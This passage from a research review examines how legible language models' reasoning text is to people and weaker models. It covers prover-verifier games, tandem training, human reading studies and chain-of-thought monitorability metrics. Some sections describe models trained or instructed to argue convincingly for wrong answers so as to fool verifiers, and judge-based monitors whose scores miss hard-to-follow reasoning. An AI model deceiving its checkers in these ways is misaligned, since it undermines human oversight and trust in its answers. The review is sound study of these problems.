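However, the harm is not universal. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to give correct answers to 40 kinds of puzzle. They deleted the final answer from its reasoning text and asked GPT-4o mini to work out the answer from the remaining text, once with the original question and once without it. They counted the reasoning text as sufficient by itself if GPT-4o mini gave the same answer both times.

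Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks and reliably rose only on those where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where the reasoning text ended up nearly useless to the second model and had little effect on the first model's own answer, the first model did about as well when trained to answer without any reasoning text. It apparently did not need the text for those tasks, so training for correct answers did nothing to keep the text informative. In OpenAI's experiment, the text had instead become long and repetitive, so training only for correct answers seems able to damage legibility in more than one way.

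Yu and colleagues then added a reward for sufficiency. The reasoning text improved and accuracy stayed about the same. The improvement remained when they also deleted any restatement of the question, which the model could have used to raise its score easily. But sufficiency is a lenient standard, because it only requires the text to point to one answer. A clear argument for a wrong answer would pass.

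On eight tasks where the reasoning text had been nearly useless, the researchers showed the model worked solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. With larger sets of examples, final accuracy was roughly 50% to 63%, compared with about 30% without examples, and the text became much more sufficient. Clarity and accuracy improved together, though the examples also taught the model how to approach the puzzles.

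*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward for keeping reasoning text in one language, which its developers added because reinforcement learning had led to mixed languages. When they tested the reward on a smaller model, the text became more readable and mathematics scores stayed about the same, but coding scores fell slightly.

### Separating the working from the write-up

Kirchner and colleagues proposed a way to avoid the legibility tax. One model would solve the problem however worked best, and another would turn its working into a proof people could read. They thought this might also be safer, since training a model to make its working look good could teach it to hide its intentions.

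Kim and Lee built a version of this. They trained a "solver" only for correctness and then froze it. A "translator" rewrote the solver's solution and earned reward for keeping its answer and convincing a small verifier. If the answer was wrong, the translator still had to keep it but lost reward for making it convincing. As in the original game, a sneaky translator wrote convincing cases for wrong answers.

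The solver got 57.0% of a set of grade-school problems right, and the translator's versions got 56.9%, so translation lost almost no accuracy. An ordinary prover-verifier game with the same models reached only 22.3%.

Much of this follows from the design, because a translator that copies the solver's answer is as accurate as the solver. Kim and Lee did not test with people whether the rewritten solutions are easier to check, which is the claim that needs testing. They observed that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured during training. They also acknowledge that their ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing its proof. The models were also old and small, with a starting accuracy of 9.6%.

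They also argue that the 2024 definition of completeness makes the tax look more inevitable than it is. That definition requires the prover to be right about every problem, while Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the prover's correct solutions. Under their definition, a model that fails on some problems can still count as fully checkable.

Separating the two texts makes it harder for readers to learn how the system reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if it keeps the solver's answer, which is a much weaker standard than requiring it to reflect the process that produced the answer. A translator could meet their standard with a tidy proof unrelated to the solver's working, much as the Claude model described carrying the 1 when it had added the numbers another way.

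In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), the writer also doesn't have to solve the problem. The model receives both the question and the solution and is trained to write the explanation, with a reward based on how useful the explanation is to a student model.

### Taking turns with a weaker model

Another approach has the weaker reader continue the solution instead of scoring it. In *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a stronger "senior" model and a weaker "junior" model wrote solutions together, with a coin toss deciding which one wrote each new word. Only the senior was trained, and it learned from the solutions that reached the right answer. The senior therefore did best by writing text that the junior could continue correctly.

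In one test, the senior wrote its calculations in double angle brackets, a notation the junior did not use. Within 20 training updates, the share of the senior's answers in this notation fell from 99% to zero. The senior's accuracy working alone fell from 39% to 33%, still above the junior's 24%.

West and colleagues attribute this drop in accuracy to their simple training method rather than to another legibility tax. When they trained the senior by the same method without the junior, its accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 40% to 34%, and it kept using the bracket notation. A modified method prevented most of the loss and still removed the notation.

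Jiao and colleagues applied the idea to competition mathematics with a newer model, Qwen3-4B. They gave each model four attempts per problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Working alone, the tandem-trained senior solved 54.9% of problems and a senior trained only for correctness solved 55.6%, a difference well within the margin of error. When each senior alternated reasoning steps with the junior, the tandem-trained one kept 99.8% of its solo score and the other kept 94.3%. The junior also predicted the tandem-trained senior's text better, word by word.

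Their other comparisons show that more predictable text can still come with a lower score. When they stopped ordinary training early, or strongly penalized the senior for departing from the junior's habits, its text became about as predictable as the tandem-trained senior's or slightly more so. But its solo score fell to 53.1% with early stopping and 50.2% with the penalty. Tandem training avoided most of that loss but took more computing time, 9.4 hours against 7.8.

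| Study and method | Accuracy, trained for correctness only | Accuracy, also trained for a weaker reader | Who tested legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues, prover-verifier game | about 80% | about 60% | People with 45 seconds |
| Kim and Lee, prover-verifier game | 57.0% | 22.3% | A small verifier model |
| Kim and Lee, separate translator | 57.0% | 56.9% | A small verifier model |
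| Jiao and colleagues, tandem training | 55.6% | 54.9% | A weaker model |

When the reader is another model, the tax therefore looks avoidable, or at least much smaller than in 2024. Whether it persists for human readers is unknown, because the newer methods have no test equivalent to OpenAI's timed one. Continuing a solution is also different from checking it. Jiao and colleagues note that the pair may succeed because the junior corrects errors or solves part of the problem itself, without understanding the senior's reasoning.

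### Testing soundness since 2024

Tandem training and the sufficiency reward include no sneaky prover, so they do not test whether a reader would reject a persuasive wrong solution. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extends that part of the game to several forms of exchange between a verifier and one or more provers, and tests them on checking computer code.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tests soundness with recent models and no special training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the correct answers to 198 difficult science questions and told to argue for a plausible wrong answer to each. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it for up to 12 rounds without knowing about the deception. Haiku accepted the wrong answer 6.1% of the time. The rate was 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that it faced a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defense.

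Haiku may have rejected some of the wrong answers because it already knew the right ones, so these rates do not show how well it could follow Sonnet's arguments. The rates also cover only two ways of instructing a model to deceive. A prover trained over many rounds to find the verifier's weak points, as in OpenAI's game, would probably fool it more often.

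## How well people follow the reasoning text that models write

In OpenAI's experiment, rewarding a model for correct answers made its solutions harder for people to check. Developers have since trained many models largely this way. Several researchers have used one of them, DeepSeek-R1, to study how well people follow the reasoning text such models write, because it is openly available and anyone can read its reasoning in full.

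### Text that helps models and tires readers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested whether the reasoning text that is most useful for training a model is also the easiest for people to follow. They used questions about overlapping events. One question lists a man's employers, with dates, and asks who else employed him while he worked at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975.

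They prepared four kinds of text for such questions:

- R1's full reasoning text
- a summary of that text in under 100 words, which OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote
- an explanation of the answer, which GPT-4o mini wrote after seeing R1's text
- two sentences from a simple program, which named the time relation (such as "during") and quoted the relevant fact.

They then trained four small models on each kind of text. R1's text produced the highest accuracy in three of the four models, and the program's sentences produced lower accuracy than the summaries and explanations.

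The researchers hired 100 participants online to rate the texts, 25 for each kind. Each participant read five questions with the model's answer and one kind of text, then rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). At the end, they rated how demanding the work had been, also from 1 to 5.

| Rating | R1's text | Summary | Explanation | Program's sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
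| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Understood why the model concluded as it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Readers gave R1's text the worst ratings, although it was the best training material. They rated the program's sentences highest for clarity, but those sentences were poor training material. R1's scores of 3.3 to 3.5 were still above the midpoint, so its readers leaned slightly towards agreeing that they could follow the text.

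The workload scores are less reliable. The researchers found no significant difference in mental demand between R1's text and the summaries, which is hard to reconcile with scores of 4.65 and 2.87. The differences in how well people felt they could follow the text were significant.

A longer paper on the same project, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), adds that a text can be useful for training even when its content is wrong. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, answered 52.9% of the test questions correctly after training on the program's correct sentences, 60.3% after training on answers alone, and 63.9% after training on sentences that named the wrong relation and the wrong facts, followed by the right answer. The advantage of wrong sentences over correct ones didn't hold for the larger Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 79.3% with wrong sentences and 82.0%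 with correct ones.

These results are about which texts are worth training on. They don't show that models with higher solo accuracy explain themselves worse, because the researchers did not compare the writing of more and less accurate models. The participants also never had to find a mistake, so their ratings don't show whether they could check the texts.

### Which sentences matter to the model

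Another experiment tested whether people can tell how one sentence of a reasoning text affects the next. The researchers used grade-school word problems and wrote 50 multiple-choice questions with a removal test:

1. DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-32B, another open model, solves a problem, and the researchers split its reasoning text into sentences.
2. They pick a target sentence, delete one earlier sentence, and have the model write the target again. They turn off the randomness in the model's output, so any change comes from the deletion.
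3. A language model rates how close the new sentence is in meaning to the original. If the two differ a lot, the deleted sentence counts as crucial.
4. A participant reads the original text up to the target and chooses the crucial sentence from four earlier ones. As a hint, she sees how the target would have begun without it.

In one problem, Toulouse has twice as many sheep as Charleston, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Seattle has 20. In the target sentence, the model calculates Charleston's sheep as 4 times 20. The crucial sentence was "Seattle has 20 sheep," but most participants chose the one that gives Charleston four times as many sheep as Seattle. The model had repeated that fact just before the target sentence, so deleting the earlier mention made little difference.

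The 80 participants chose the crucial sentence 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48%. People with a background in science or engineering did no better than others, and spending longer on a question didn't help.

Agreement among participants didn't help much either. At least half of the participants chose the same sentence on 25 of the questions, and that sentence was right on 10 of them, or 40%. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, but no whole number of right answers out of 25 produces that figure.) With so few questions, 40% isn't clearly better than guessing.

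Accuracy was 38% on DeepSeek-R1's text and 21% on Qwen's. Since 21% is below chance, people reading Qwen's text seem to have had a consistent but often wrong idea of which sentences mattered, rather than just guessing.

A reader may not need to know which sentence is crucial in this sense. In another problem, a man buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second one at 60% of the price. The model correctly reaches $64 and then writes, "Wait, is that right?" The crucial sentence for this target question was the first one, "Okay, let's see," because without it the model would have gone on to state the total. Most participants chose the sentence where the model works out the discounted price as $3.

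Their choice didn't correctly explain what made the model pause. But someone checking the bill needs the $3, and "Okay, let's see" would be no use to her.

The test can also miss sentences that did influence the model. If a text gives a fact twice, deleting either mention may not change the model's answer, even though the answer depended on that fact. Deleting a sentence also leaves the model with a text it might never have written, so its output from that text may not reflect how it reached its original answer.

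The 29% figure is good evidence that people can't work out a model's process from its reasoning text, but weak evidence about whether a student could check that text or learn from it.

### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

A reader may follow every step and still find that the steps don't support the answer. This is hard to measure in ordinary prose because someone has to judge each step. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* by using iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems. The software that generates each problem also records which quantities each step should use, so a program can check a model's reasoning text line by line.

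Their model was about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They trained it only on valid solutions to problems that needed up to 15 operations, then tested it on longer problems. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with invalid reasoning text. At 23 operations, the hardest level, 31.6% did (750 of 2,376).

The checking program couldn't read 352 of those 750 texts because they were so malformed, and another 14 had errors such as using a quantity before defining it. A careful reader would probably notice many of these. But the other 384 looked fine until the program compared them with the problem. None of the 750 failed because of an arithmetic error, so someone who only redid the sums would have missed about half of the invalid texts.

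In most of the 384 cases, the model used the wrong quantity in some step. Suppose a salt marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands, and a step should add the number of glands per manatee to something else. If the model adds the number of manatees instead, it still gets the right total because both numbers are 21. In 234 cases, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one, as in this example. In another 119, the model later multiplied its wrong value by zero, which removed the error.

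Such coincidences are probably more common in iGSM than elsewhere because its arithmetic wraps around after 22, like the hours on a clock. There are only 23 possible values, and zeros are common. With ordinary numbers, the same mistakes would more often have led to a wrong answer, and the 31.6% would presumably be lower. Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying results from such small models directly to leading systems.

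The model's answers were still more likely to be correct when its reasoning text was valid. At 23 operations, 94% of answers with valid text were correct, compared with 32% of those with invalid text. A reader who could check the text against the problem would therefore learn a lot about whether to trust the answer.

The researchers also trained models on solutions whose opening sentences had their words scrambled. When the first 30% of sentences were scrambled, the model learned to write scrambled openings too, and none of its texts passed the checks. It still solved 75% of 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without any reasoning text. A text can apparently help a model find the answer even when part of it is gibberish to a reader.

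### Preferred formats and caught errors

If people can't rely on the steps being valid, they have to be able to spot the bad ones. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether the format of the text makes this easier. They had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats:

- a direct answer, with little or no working
- plain step-by-step text
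- one of five attempts, chosen by majority vote on the answer
- a plan, followed by its execution
- a series of smaller questions, each with its answer
- a general template, filled in for the problem.

The problems came from three sets: grade-school mathematics, questions that combine facts from several passages, and puzzles in logic and arithmetic. The researchers kept 27 problems, all of which GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format. For some of these, they then inserted one error into the text, either a wrong calculation or a false premise.

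The researchers recruited fifty people in university classes, and each person worked on three problems from one set. On one problem they looked for errors, on another they identified important steps, and on the third they rated how much they would rely on the text and how easy it was to understand. They saw each problem in all six formats and chose a favorite at the end.

| Format | Favorite of | False alarms on sound text | Errors located | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) |
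|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |
| Plain step-by-step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| Majority of attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |
| Plan and execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| Smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
| Template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats with more structure but check plain text better. The overall vote only weakly supports the preference, since 13 people chose the plan and 11 chose plain text. The preference was clearer when people judged the formats on specific qualities. Asked which format gave the most confidence in a decision, 16 people named the plan, 15 the smaller questions and 4 the plain text. For supporting critical evaluation, 16 people thought the smaller questions were best, compared with 6 for plain text.

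People located 95.5% of the errors in plain text and nearly as many in the smaller questions (90.5%), but only 57.1% in plans. The gap between plain text and plans is probably too large to be chance.

The difference in false alarms is less certain because each person judged each format for errors once, so each rate is based on fewer than 50 judgments. The rates are consistent with 2 false alarms in 26 judgments for plain text and 5 in 24 for smaller questions. If those are the counts, the best and worst formats differ by three false alarms.

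The design may also have made errors easier to find than they would be in practice. Participants saw the same problem six times, with errors in only some versions, so they could have found a mistake by noticing a contradiction between two versions. The researchers also put errors into the fact-combining questions in only two formats, the smaller questions and the template, so the test wasn't quite the same for every format.

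People also disagreed about which steps mattered. The researchers asked them which step led most directly to the answer and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement ranged from 0.11 for the template to 0.37 for the majority format. Part of the poor result in the removal experiment may therefore come from disagreement among people rather than from the models, since people disagreed even when they only had to judge the text in front of them.

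### Judging the explanation instead

One reply is that reasoning text is working material, like a mathematician's scratch paper, so nobody should expect a reader to follow it, and researchers should instead judge the explanation that a model writes afterwards. TechTalks' *Why we misinterpret LLM 'reasoning'* (2025), an article on a technology news site, quotes researchers who argue that reasoning text may look like human scratch work without serving the same purposes, and that this resemblance doesn't make it a reliable justification of the answer.

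Bhambri and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and recommend that developers produce explanations for users separately from the text that helps the model. Leading developers already do something like this. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of the reasoning text.

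The ratings that Bhambri and colleagues collected partly support the reply. People found the summaries and explanations much easier to follow than R1's own text, and felt they better understood why the model had reached its answer. But a different model, GPT-4o mini, wrote both from R1's text, so the higher ratings can't show that readers knew more about how R1 had reached its answers.

The explanations weren't a very clean test of the reply either. Many of them read like more scratch work, with remarks about what the user seemed to want. One question was about the Canadian politician Pierre-Joseph-Olivier Chauveau, and its list of dates showed him holding two other offices while he sat in the House of Commons. R1's text and the program's sentences both named the two offices, but the explanation counted only one, on the grounds that nobody can sit in both chambers of parliament at once. People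 still rated the explanations about 4.3 out of 5 on average for consistency with the facts.

Shortening a text can also remove a useful warning. On another question, the summary of R1's text left out a warning that two of the positions listed for a French politician, including one as an Anglican bishop, looked like errors in the data.

Palod and colleagues tested the reply more directly by asking high-school graduates to judge whether R1's answers were right. The questions were difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and few of the participants could solve them. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. One group of 25 saw only the answers. Four other groups of 25 each saw one addition: R1's reasoning text, a summary of it, an explanation that argued for the answer, or an explanation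 that argued both for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | All judgments correct | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | not asked |
| R1's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

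People rated the one-sided explanations most helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, and R1's own text least helpful. But they were no better at judging whether answers were correct with the one-sided explanations than with R1's text, and they accepted slightly more of the wrong ones. This weakens the reply, because an explanation written for readers can seem more helpful to them than the working text without helping them catch more mistakes.

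The evidence is weak, though, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The largest difference in how often groups accepted wrong answers was 11 percentage points, between one-sided and two-sided explanations, and its margin of error is about 14 points. Palod and colleagues also claim that one-sided explanations and reasoning text create false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But by that measure the group that saw only answers did worst, at 47.3%, while the other groups ranged from 40.9% to 43.9%.

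Two-sided explanations look the most promising because people who saw them accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answers. They are also closest to what the reply recommends, since they are written for someone who has to decide whether to believe the answer.

The difficulty of following R1's text may have helped people judge its answers. When people rated the text unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgments were right. When they rated it helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgments were right. The difference could be chance, or R1's text may have been more confusing when R1 had trouble solving the problem.

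## Weaker models as stand-ins for human readers

Palod and colleagues recruited 125 people and still had too few judgments to tell most of their formats apart. Researchers who want more data often use a stand-in reader, a model assigned to follow, check or use a text in a person's place. One study below collected about 6.4 million readings this way, compared with the 15,983 human judgments in OpenAI's main experiment.

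A model also doesn't tire, and other researchers can repeat the test later with the same model. Unlike a person, a model can read the same solution many times, cut off at a different point each time, without remembering the earlier readings.

### What a stand-in has to get right

A stand-in reader can be less capable than a person, but the same texts have to help or confuse both. This may fail because the model has already learned the answer, or because it fills in a missing step that would have stopped a person. It can also read thousands of words without losing patience. It may share habits with the model that wrote the text, because developers train many models on similar material. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations seemed to help model readers far more than people, though much of that gap came from letting the models decline to guess.

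The obvious way to check whether models can stand in for human readers is to give both the same texts. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) did this on a small scale in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*. They took one model's reasoning text for a medical calculation, removed any statement of the answer, and gave the text to other models. Sharing a text raised the rate at which five models agreed on an answer from 25% to as much as 66%. Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare then rated texts from four set-ups for clarity and preferred those that had produced more agreement among the models.

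This is encouraging, but it comes from only four set-ups, and the participants rated the texts without using them to solve anything. The texts also led models to agree on wrong answers. Pal and colleagues warn that models may share a bias towards a particular explanation, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence about people.

### Finishing a stronger model's solution

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Trace Legibility*, tested how much a strong model's reasoning text helps a weak model solve the same problem. The revised version of the study covers 84,396 reasoning texts by 12 openly available models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, and logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The two main weak readers were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which solved about 20% to 27% of the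 problems on their own.

The test works as follows:

1. A strong model solves a problem. The researchers keep its reasoning text only if the final answer is right.
2. They give a weak model the problem and the first three sentences of the text, and it tries to finish the solution.
3. They repeat this with the first six sentences, the first nine, and so on to the end.
4. They record how often the weak model gets the right answer at each point.

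If a text skips steps that the weak model needs, its accuracy should stay low until the text gives the answer away. Let f(k) be the share of problems that the weak model gets right after reading the first k of m equal portions. First-order transfer utility is the average over all the portions:

first-order utility = (f(1) + f(2) + … + f(m)) / m.

The researchers used 50 portions. The example below is invented and uses five.

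| Share of the text shown | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's accuracy with Model A's texts | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Reader's accuracy with Model B's texts | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 90% |

Model A's first-order utility is (20 + 30 + 50 + 70 + 90) / 5, or 52%. Model B's is 32%, although the reader does equally well with both once it has the whole text.

A model could score highly by putting the answer in its first sentence. Second-order transfer utility is meant to catch this by measuring how evenly the help is spread. Of the problems that the reader ever gets right, let q(k) be the share that it first gets right after portion k. Then

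second-order utility = −(q(1) log q(1) + … + q(m) log q(m)) / log m,

where a portion with no first successes adds zero. The result is 1 if first successes are spread evenly over the portions and 0 if they all come at the same point. If the reader never loses an answer once it has it, Model A scores 0.98 and Model B, whose help comes mostly at the end, scores 0.62. In the real data, second-order utility had a correlation of −0.91 with the length of the text, so it mostly shows which models write briefly.

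### Are more accurate models less helpful to read?

The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 on first-order utility. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and first-order utility, which would mean that more accurate models tend to write less helpful reasoning text. The table averages the models' scores over the three datasets. The last column excludes every portion of text in which the model had already stated the answer.

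| Model | Solo accuracy | First-order utility (rank) | Without stated answers (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.3% | 43.0% (11) | 38.2% (12) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.0% | 43.6% (9) | 39.1% (11) |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70.3% | 61.2% (1) | 44.7% (6) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.7% | 56.9% (3) | 52.6% (2) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68.3% | 43.3% (10) | 42.5% (8) |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.3% | 47.8% (6) | 45.7% (4) |
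| Magistral-Small | 62.3% | 41.8% (12) | 40.7% (10) |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 57.7% | 60.3% (2) | 57.9% (1) |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 48.0% (5) | 45.3% (5) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53.3% | 44.0% (8) | 41.9% (9) |
| QwQ-32B | 51.3% | 52.5% (4) | 50.1% (3) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.3% | 45.1% (7) | 43.6% (7) |

The table doesn't show a clear trend. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranks third in accuracy and first in utility, and the six lowest utility scores are within about three points of one another.

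The figure of −0.39 also overstates the pattern. It is calculated from 36 cases, one for each model on each dataset. All 12 models had higher utility on the science questions than on the mathematics, and all except QwQ-32B had lower accuracy on science, so the difference between subjects adds to the correlation. Within each dataset, the correlation is only −0.25 for mathematics, −0.13 for science and −0.06 for the LSAT. Across the 12 averages in the table it is −0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.68 to 0.45. The researchers give a much narrower interval for their own figure, −0.42 to −0.36, but it covers only the uncertainty from sampling texts, not the chance that 12 other models would have given a different result.

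The March version shows how much the choice of models matters. It used word puzzles instead of the LSAT and a small Llama model from Nvidia instead of Kimi. The Llama model was the least accurate of the 12 but ranked first on utility. With the word puzzles, the utility rankings also correlated poorly across datasets, averaging 0.17, compared with 0.81 in the revised version.

The last column of the table supports the researchers' claim better. Kimi often states the answer early, and it falls to sixth place when those portions are excluded. The two most accurate models then have the two lowest scores, and the correlation across the 12 models becomes −0.37. With so few models, that correlation is still compatible with no relationship.

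Some of the remaining difference in scores may come from the choice of problems. The researchers kept only correct solutions, so each model was scored only on problems it had solved. GPT-OSS-120B solved 96% of the mathematics problems and QwQ-32B solved 40%, so GPT-OSS-120B's set probably includes many harder ones. A weak reader would presumably finish those less often, whichever model wrote the solution.

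A fairer comparison would use only problems that every model solved. The researchers used 1,761 such problems for a different question, whether reward models (which score outputs during training) favor more helpful texts, and found no sign that they do. But a set like this leaves out the hardest problems, where a reader most needs help.

Pal and colleagues trained two small models with rewards for correct medical calculations, so they could compare each model before and after training instead of comparing different models. The first model's accuracy rose from 12% to 45%, and the average accuracy of other models that read its text rose from 25% to 44%. The second model improved from 11% to 18%, but its readers' accuracy stayed at about 30%. Neither model's text became less helpful to readers as the model became more accurate. However, these figures include texts that led to wrong answers,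 so readers may have improved simply because more of the texts were right.

### Would people rank the texts the same way?

The utility rankings hardly depend on which model is the reader. Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B ranked the writers similarly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.96, and so did the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. The one sign of bias was that writers built on Qwen models rose by an average of two places in mathematics when the reader was also from the Qwen family. Human readers have no such connection to any of the writers.

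Length is a greater worry. First-order utility correlated with text length at 0.68, so models that wrote more tended to help weak readers more. The opposite may be true for people. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third on utility, but participants in Bhambri and colleagues' study found its text demanding to read. Roytburg and colleagues had people check parts of their measurements, such as how often a text changes course, but did not test whether people could finish a problem from a partial text.

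The researchers also asked the weak models whether whole solutions were correct, to test whether texts that help a reader finish a solution also help her check one. Some of the solutions contained the strong models' own mistakes, and others contained an error that Gemini 2.5 Pro had inserted. In mathematics, Phi-3-Mini was better at catching errors in texts from models with higher utility, with correlations of 0.81 for the natural mistakes and 0.85 for the inserted ones. On the science questions, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.06. Phi-3-Mini was barely better than chance at judging the science solutions, so those correlations mean little except to show that a stand-in is useful only where it can do the task.

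### Asking a model for a score

Asking a judge model to grade a text is cheaper than having a weak model use it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) provides grading instructions for two properties, each scored from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the text unaided, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning they would need to reach the answer.

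The instructions include graded examples for a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4, where the task is to find the longest side.

| Reasoning text | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names the Pythagorean theorem and works through each step to 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the same reasoning in German, although the question was in English | 0 | 4 |
| Says only that it must compute the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
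| Works through the steps to 5, then rejects them in favor of an invented "Newton's law of triangles" | 4 | 4 |

The last text gets full marks, provided the final answer is 5, because the judge ignores wrong turns as long as the necessary reasoning is there. This suits the researchers' purpose of finding out whether someone monitoring a model could see the reasoning behind what it does. But the same text would badly confuse a student trying to learn geometry.

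Emmons and colleagues checked the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by damaging good texts. When they put a text into code or replaced its words with nonsense, its legibility score fell to between 0% and 50% of the maximum. When they removed important steps, its coverage score fell. They then scored five models on difficult questions that the models had answered correctly. Legibility ranged from 97.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%.

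The judge can evidently recognize gibberish, but these scores barely separate one readable text from another. GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage, although weak models got little help from its text in Roytburg and colleagues' test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% for legibility, but Bhambri and colleagues' participants gave its text only middling ratings for how well they could follow it. The tasks were different, but a judge model may well find a text easy to follow when a person would not. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that the judge's ability determines which steps it treats as unnecessary to include.

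All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may not score as well. Emmons and colleagues warn that more reinforcement learning could make reasoning text harder to follow. The invented shorthand reported for GPT-6 Astra suggests this can happen in a current model. Outside researchers also have trouble running the test on leading proprietary models. Roytburg and colleagues left them out of their March version because the developers' interfaces returned only summaries of the reasoning text.

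### Meaningless passages in reasoning text

Some reasoning text is unreadable to anyone. For example, OpenAI's o3 wrote "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions," according to the LessWrong discussion *the unintelligibility is ours*. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) used GPT-4o as a judge to measure how often this happens.

In one test, Jose ran DeepSeek-R1 through an outside hosting company and had it answer 100 difficult science questions three times each. The judge gave R1's reasoning texts an average illegibility score of 4.3, where higher means harder to read, and about a fifth or more of them scored 7 or above.

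*r1 cot illegibility revisited*, a research note by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, repeats the test with a different hosting company. The average score fell to 2.28, and no text scored above 5. R1's share of wrong answers also fell, from 40.3% to 28.8%. On the questions where the original texts had been least legible, that share fell from 78% to 48%.

The first company had probably set the model up badly, which would mean that much of the gibberish was not typical of R1. Jose found this convincing and replied that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its conclusions. He also reported feedback that the judge had inflated the scores of some legible texts because they were hard to follow. He still finds it interesting that models seemed to get some use out of illegible text. The judge seems to have been right that many of the original texts were gibberish, but its scores couldn't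 show whether the model or the company running it was at fault.

### Well-rated explanations that didn't help

Models can also stand in for people who use an explanation to make a decision. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of a program that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. A standard method calculated how much each input, such as the previous week's use, raised or lowered the forecast, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned those numbers into prose. In the team's earlier work, judge models had rated such explanations 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 on qualities like plausibility and coherence.

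The same two models then acted as readers and made 2,730 judgments in five experiments. They always saw the forecast and its inputs, and usually the calculated contributions. The researchers varied whether the models also saw the prose.

| Task | Correct without the explanation | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how far off a forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
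| Predict how the forecast moves when an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge a new forecast after studying five earlier ones | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Accept a forecast based on normal data | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Reject a forecast based on tampered data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically significant, though the experiments were too small to rule out a modest benefit. In the second experiment, some readers saw an explanation written for a different week. They got 45.8% right, about the same as everyone else, and were about as confident as readers who saw the correct explanation. The readers don't seem to have relied much on the content of the explanations.

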